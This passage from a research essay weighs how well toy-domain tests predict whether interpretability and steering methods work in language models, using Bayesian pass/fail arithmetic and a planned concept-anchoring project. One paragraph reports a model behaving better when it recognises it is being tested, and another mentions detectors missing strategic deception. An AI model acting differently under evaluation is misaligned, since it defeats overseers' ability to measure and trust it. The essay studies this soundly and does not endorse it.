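Part of the failure came from the descriptions used to choose directions. When Wu and colleagues instead used the labelled examples to choose a direction from the same autoencoder, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the autoencoder often contained a good detector with a different description. Their detection test may also have been easy, since a method that only counted words scored 0.914.

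Steering fell from 0.165 to 0.157 even though detection improved. The linear probe shows this mismatch more clearly, with nearly the best detection score and the worst steering score in the table. Madsen and colleagues pointed out that a model may not use the information a probe can read. Even a perfect score on the board games would therefore have been weak evidence about steering.

Later work has recovered some of the lost performance. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) chose directions by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised steering scores on all three models tested, but the relative gain was smallest on the largest model.

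Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic descriptions with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With these tags, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA's steering score but remained behind prompting. However, Jørgensen and Hansen first screened out directions that seemed unlikely to steer well, then kept the 50 best matches between a direction and a tag. Their result therefore shows that some directions steer well, but not that a developer with a particular concept in mind would find a good direction for it.

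AxBench tests how well methods add concepts, which gives prompting an advantage because these models learned to follow instructions. A developer who wants to remove an ability from a model with public weights can't rely on a prompt, since users can delete it. The benchmark therefore gives good reason to doubt sparse autoencoders as a general steering tool, but weaker reason to doubt them for removing abilities.

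### Invariant risk minimisation

A network often learns to rely on a cue that happens to match the right answer in its training data, such as grass in photographs of cows, and then fails when the cue is missing. To prevent this, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed training on data from several sources, called domains, and favouring features whose relationship to the answer is the same in all of them (*Invariant Risk Minimization*, 2019).

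In the toy problem Colored MNIST, a model has to tell whether a handwritten digit is below 5. A random 25% of the images have the wrong label, so the digit's shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. Each digit is also coloured red or green, so that colour predicts the label better than shape does in training but very badly in the test.

| Rule | First training domain | Second training domain | Test domain |
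|---|---|---|---|
| Go by colour | 90% correct | 80% correct | 10% correct |
| Go by shape | 75% correct | 75% correct | 75% correct |

Ordinary training simply reduces the average error, so it favours colour. Invariant risk minimisation adds a penalty for each domain:

total loss = sum over domains of [error + λ × (gradient of the error with respect to s)²],

where s is a number that multiplies all the network's outputs, and the gradient is measured at s = 1. The penalty is 0 only if making the network more or less confident would not reduce its error in any domain.

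On the scale that such networks use for their outputs, the correct confidence is ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.2 for a rule that is right 90% of the time and ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.4 for a rule that is right 80% of the time. A network that relies on colour can't have the correct confidence in both training domains, so it always incurs a penalty. A network that relies on shape can avoid the penalty completely, because the correct confidence for shape is ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.1 in both domains.

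Invariant risk minimisation got 67% of the test images right on this problem, while ordinary training got only 17%. A perfect shape rule would get 75%.

Two members of the same team, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, then ran a much broader comparison in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). Their test suite, DomainBed, compared 14 training methods on seven image collections, using the same networks and tuning effort for each method. The collections included wildlife photographs from cameras in different places, and objects shown in photographs, cartoons and sketches. Invariant risk minimisation averaged 65.4% across the seven collections, and ordinary training averaged 66.6%. Invariant risk minimisation was slightly ahead on the wildlife photographs but 7 percentage points behind on DomainNet, the largest collection.

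DomainBed also included Colored MNIST, where the result depended on how the researchers chose settings such as λ. When they chose the settings with the best accuracy on held-out images from the training domains, invariant risk minimisation and ordinary training both got only about 10% right in the domain with reversed colours. When they chose the settings using images from the reversed domain, invariant risk minimisation got about 59% right and ordinary training about 29%.

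This is because a network that classifies by colour averages 85% accuracy in the training domains, while one that classifies by shape averages 75% (see the table). Anyone who chooses settings by training-domain accuracy will therefore choose a penalty too weak to work. To choose a strong enough penalty, they need examples of the change that the method is supposed to handle without having seen it.

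The toy problem also left out most of what makes photographs difficult. It had one misleading cue, whose strength was designed to differ between training domains. A photograph can contain many misleading cues, and some may be equally strong in every training domain. The penalty cannot distinguish those cues from the real features.

### Why gradient routing carried over better

These three cases cannot be used to estimate how often toy results carry over to larger models, because they were chosen for being well documented, and a method that fails after its toy test may leave no published record. Even in a random sample, one success in three would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91% (95% confidence interval). The cases are more useful for understanding the toy tests themselves.

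Researchers tested gradient routing in much the same way at every model size, by checking whether deleting the chosen part of the network removes what they put there. The tests became harder, with missing labels, attempts to reteach the material and comparisons with filtering, but they still measured the outcome a developer would care about. For sparse autoencoders, what the tests measured changed. The synthetic and board-game tests measured whether directions match known facts, while AxBench also measured whether they control what a model writes.

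The methods also differ in what they need from the network or the data. Gradient routing creates the structure it later uses, by deciding which weights can learn from which examples. A sparse autoencoder must find structure that training has already produced. Invariant risk minimisation needs the training domains to differ in a way that exposes the misleading cue. An experimenter can build that structure or those differences into a toy domain, but nobody can guarantee them in a realistic one.

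Like gradient routing, anchoring arranges the network during training. However, its toy results share a weakness with Colored MNIST, because Fraser and Wielopolski chose their training schedules by eye, knowing which arrangement of colours they wanted. No such arrangement is known for a concept such as sycophancy. The automatic search over the colour transformer's settings relied less on judgement by eye, but its score still depended partly on how well alignment followed a known pattern of similarity between colours.

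The original version of gradient routing also changed. Shilov and colleagues moved the mask from activations to weights, Roland and colleagues used separate modules, and Ward and colleagues added new neurons to a model after its initial training. These versions kept the idea that a developer can reserve part of a network for a topic and delete that part later. This is encouraging for the version of anchoring with a reserved dimension, which depends on the same idea. It is little evidence for or against the claim that removing a concept will do more damage to concepts more similar to it, because none of the routing experiments tested this. The closest they came was the list of places that clustered around California.

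## Deciding when to leave the toy domain

Fraser could test anchoring on ordinary text now or keep testing it on colour. A failure on colour would be easier to explain, but a success on text would be much stronger evidence that the method is useful. The choice depends on how much another colour result could change expectations of how well anchoring will work in language models.

### Failures that are easy to explain

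Fraser's main reason for testing transformers on colour first, given in the current proposal on Manifund, is that a toy domain "keeps a negative result interpretable". If a developer failed to remove flattery from a language model, the method might be sound and the failure due to poor labels, a model too small to learn what flattery is, or faulty training code.

Fraser has already had one such failure on colour. The transformers could not answer equations held out of training when the language of four-letter colour names had only 27 colours. Fraser later found that no model could have answered them, because 27 colours are too few to express the mixtures properly. The failure came from the domain rather than the model, so failures in a toy domain can mislead too. But Fraser could find the cause by studying the equations, which nobody could do with a language model's training text.

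*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument. Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of a two-billion-parameter language model to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, each using one to four of ten facts about a case. They tested whether interpretability tools helped another model predict the decisions. When the trained models gave no explanation or a false one, the best tools raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, and several others, including sparse autoencoders, gave no reliable help. They argue that methods that struggle with such simple rules are unlikely to succeed in a real audit. This is a good reason to take failures in an easy setting seriously, but not a reason to trust methods that succeed there.

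### Too late, then too soon

Jesse Hoogland usually favours small toy systems as well, but saw two risks in Fraser's original plan, *Concept anchored representation engineering for alignment*. Fraser might reach small language models too late and then jump to large ones too soon. The plan went straight from small transformers to abstract concepts such as deception. Hoogland advised Fraser to spend longer on the third milestone, even if that meant dropping the fourth, and asked what simpler interventions Fraser could demonstrate in small language models.

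Fraser agreed about small transformers and pointed out that the colour-mixing model is technically a language model. Fraser said that keeping it on colour would avoid confusing a failure of the method with "I set up an LLM wrong". Fraser promised to try simpler concepts before anything like deception, and asked whether Hoogland had wanted to see natural language sooner.

| Stage | Network | What Fraser plans to anchor | Progress |
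|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Colour autoencoder | Red | Complete |
| 2 | Colour-mixing transformer | Red, then an operation such as addition | Red anchored, removal still to come |
| 3 | Small language model trained from scratch | Sentiment, formality and refusal, then a safety-relevant concept | Planned |
| 4 | Existing open language model | Probably sycophancy | Planned |

The new plan guards better against leaving the toy domain too early than against leaving it too late. Fraser budgeted 27 weeks for the second stage, none of it on ordinary text. That stage began on 13 July 2026, so the first language experiment would start in mid-January 2027 if the work stayed on schedule. A separate funding application covers the second and third stages together in 18 months, which would leave about a year for small language models. A year is far more realistic than the six to nine weeks in the original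 plan.

Refusal is probably the most useful early language target, because researchers can already find a direction for it in ordinary chat models by subtracting average activations. Fraser could remove refusal with both methods and compare the damage. Sentiment is easier to label automatically, but it affects so much of what a model writes that it may be hard to tell side effects from the intended results of removing it.

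The fourth stage changes the method as well as the model, because anchoring would start after the model had already learned sycophancy somewhere in its representations. Fraser argues for anchoring partly on the grounds that networks become harder to rearrange after early training, so anchoring might fail in this stage only because it started too late. Success in the third stage would therefore be weak evidence about the fourth, and would still stand if the fourth failed.

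### How artificial a test can be

Toy language models are a possible middle course. They train on ordinary text in the same way as large models, but have only one to four layers. Neel Nanda, who led the modular addition study, used to advocate them, arguing that small models can contain mechanisms that recur in large ones and that working on them teaches researchers which techniques to trust.

The best example of a recurring mechanism is the induction head, a part of the attention system that continues repeated sequences. If a name such as "Honus Wagner" appears early in a text, an induction head helps the model predict "Wagner" the next time it reads "Honus". Researchers found these heads in a two-layer model and then in every larger model they examined. Nanda was less sure that techniques would carry over, since some that worked well in toy models had transferred poorly. Nanda was also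 less keen on purely algorithmic tasks, and guessed that the circular method for modular addition would not appear elsewhere. That guess now looks slightly too pessimistic, since Llama also uses circular patterns when it adds.

By late 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had become more sceptical. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends grounding research in "proxy tasks", measurable tasks on today's models that track progress towards a real goal. The team leaves toy models, tiny language models and deliberately constructed model organisms off its list of generally useful settings, because research can too easily end up studying quirks of the setting. It expects such projects to make a stronger case that their task tracks something important, but does not rule them out.

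The model organisms that Szablewski and colleagues trained provide some evidence for this caution. The team adjusted the training so that the models showed each planted habit, such as a preference for Italian food, about equally often, but some models were still much easier to interpret than others. Models that had learned the habit by imitating another model's answers were usually the hardest. A researcher who tested a tool only on the easiest models would have greatly overestimated how well it works.

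The DeepMind team also drew on its own work with sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. At first it measured progress by how well the autoencoders reconstructed a model's representations. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) recalls learning little in the first half of that year, and much more once the team tried to use the autoencoders for something. They helped find unexpected explanations, but simple probes and steering vectors did better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

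Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 also influenced the decision. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests, largely because it had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector that represented this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Like steering, anchoring is meant for concepts a developer chooses in advance, so it has to compete with methods that need so little data.

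The team's advice only partly applies to anchoring, because users who download an open model can leave out a steering vector as easily as a prompt, and Fraser hopes to remove abilities from such models permanently. Tests on real models can also mislead. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now". Such a detector could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

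### What a pass is worth

A simple calculation shows how much a toy result should change someone's mind. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of methods like anchoring would work in language models. The ones that would work pass the colour test 90% of the time, and the others pass it 60% of the time.

Of 100 such methods, 20 would work in language models, and 18 of these would pass the test. Of the other 80, 48 would pass. The chance that a method works, given that it passed, is therefore

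18 / (18 + 48) = 27%.

The test would fail 2 of the methods that work and 32 of those that don't, so after a failure the chance is

2 / (2 + 32) = 6%.

Passing the test raises the chance of success by only seven percentage points, while failing it removes most of the original chance. This supports Fraser's decision to start with colour, because a test that takes little effort can prevent years of work on a method that is unlikely to succeed. It also supports Hoogland's worry, since a researcher whose methods keep passing tests like this one learns little about language models.

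| Made-up test | Pass rate if the method works in language models | Pass rate if it does not | Chance after a pass | Chance after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| Harder toy with relevant difficulties | 80% | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| Harder toy with irrelevant difficulties | 45% | 30% | 27% | 16% |
| First attempt in a small language model | 40% | 5% | 67% | 14% |

Making a toy domain harder helps only if the new difficulty resembles one in language models. Adding a second way of writing each colour might help, because it could expose an anchor that misses some forms of a concept. Representing the colours in too few dimensions would mostly halve every method's chance of passing, as in the third row. That would make a failure less informative without making a pass more informative.

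The last row reflects both Fraser's and Hoogland's arguments. Even a good method might fail at the first attempt in a language model because of problems with data or training, so after a failure the method still has a 14% chance of working. A success raises that chance to 67%, far higher than a success in any of the toy domains can. Someone who can tolerate only one failure should start with colour, but someone who can make a few attempts that use few resources should try text much earlier.

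Drug developers use the same arithmetic when they rely on laboratory and animal tests to predict what will work in people. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, write it in terms of odds:

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of good candidates / pass rate of bad ones).

For the colour test this gives 0.25 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.375, which is the same 27%. In their simulations of searches for rare successes, raising the correlation between a test and the final outcome by 0.1 could matter as much as making the testing ten or even a hundred times more efficient. Those figures don't carry over to anchoring, which is one method rather than a library of molecules, but the distinction between how well a test predicts the outcome and how efficiently it can be run still applies. Training 60 colour networks instead of one makes the result more reliable, but it doesn't make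 colour any more like language.

Scannell and Bosley also warn that an early test can predict the next test well but the final outcome badly. The autoencoder results correctly suggested that Fraser could anchor red in a transformer, but both networks handle the same smooth, well-ordered colours. Success in both is therefore weaker evidence about whether anchoring will work on text than success in two unrelated domains would be.

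A pass is even weaker evidence when it follows repeated attempts. Suppose a researcher can revise a method twice, and each of the three versions has the same independent chance of passing the colour test. A method that would fail in language models passes at least once 1 − 0.4³ = 94% of the time, and one that would work passes 99.9% of the time. A pass therefore raises the chance that the method would work in language models from 20% to only 21%. Real revisions are not independent, and some fix genuine faults, but a method that a researcher adjusted until it worked on red still needs a new test.

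Researchers could replace some of these made-up rates with evidence by testing methods in the toy domain whose performance in language models is already known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did something similar when they checked that their synthetic benchmark reproduced results from language models. For instance, one type of sparse autoencoder had reconstructed language models' representations poorly but found unusually good features, and it did the same on the synthetic data. Fraser could run gradient routing, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders on the colour transformer. If all of them removed red equally well, the colour test would be too easy, and its results wouldn't predict which methods work in language models.

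These calculations support a slight change to the order of Fraser's plan. Removing red from the transformer should come first, because a failure there would be informative and use few resources. A short pilot on text could follow, before the longer colour experiments on operations and on checking equations. The pilot could, for example, try to remove the topic of forests from a small model trained on children's stories. Gradient routing has already done this in a model with 28 million parameters, which would provide a baseline.

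### A checklist for the next experiments

1. Fix the predictions before the experiment, with numbers. Fraser already did this for anchoring in the transformer, and could do the same for removal by predicting the accuracy that will remain on red equations and on all the others. Anchoring green with every setting unchanged would show whether the recipe works on a colour that nobody tuned it for.

2. Report every run, including abandoned versions of the method. The wide spread in the autoencoder's deletion scores shows why the best run is not enough, and a count of the abandoned versions tells the reader how many chances the method had to pass.

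3. Include a simpler method that gets the same labels. Zhong and colleagues gave every tool the same ten examples as a baseline that used no tool. When the models explained their rules honestly, asking them for an explanation did as well as any tool or better. For anchoring, the natural baseline is an unanchored colour transformer in which the experimenter finds red by subtracting the average representation of unlabelled equations from that of labelled ones. If suppressing that direction works just as well, anchoring has added nothing on this task.

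4. Add one missing property at a time. Four-letter names, a second vocabulary and a second task each make colour more like language. If an experimenter added all three together and anchoring failed, the failure would be nearly as hard to explain as one in a language model.

5. State which result would end the project. The DeepMind team sets a limit of about two weeks for an exploratory idea to show promise, and recommends extending such limits no more than once. Training experiments may need longer, but they still need a limit. Fraser's proposal treats a negative result as publishable and useful for later work, without naming one that would stop it. One possible rule is to stop if most transformers can still mix red after its removal and two planned revisions fail to change this. The rule should also name the result that would send the project on to text, so that a success on colour doesn't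 just lead to another colour experiment.
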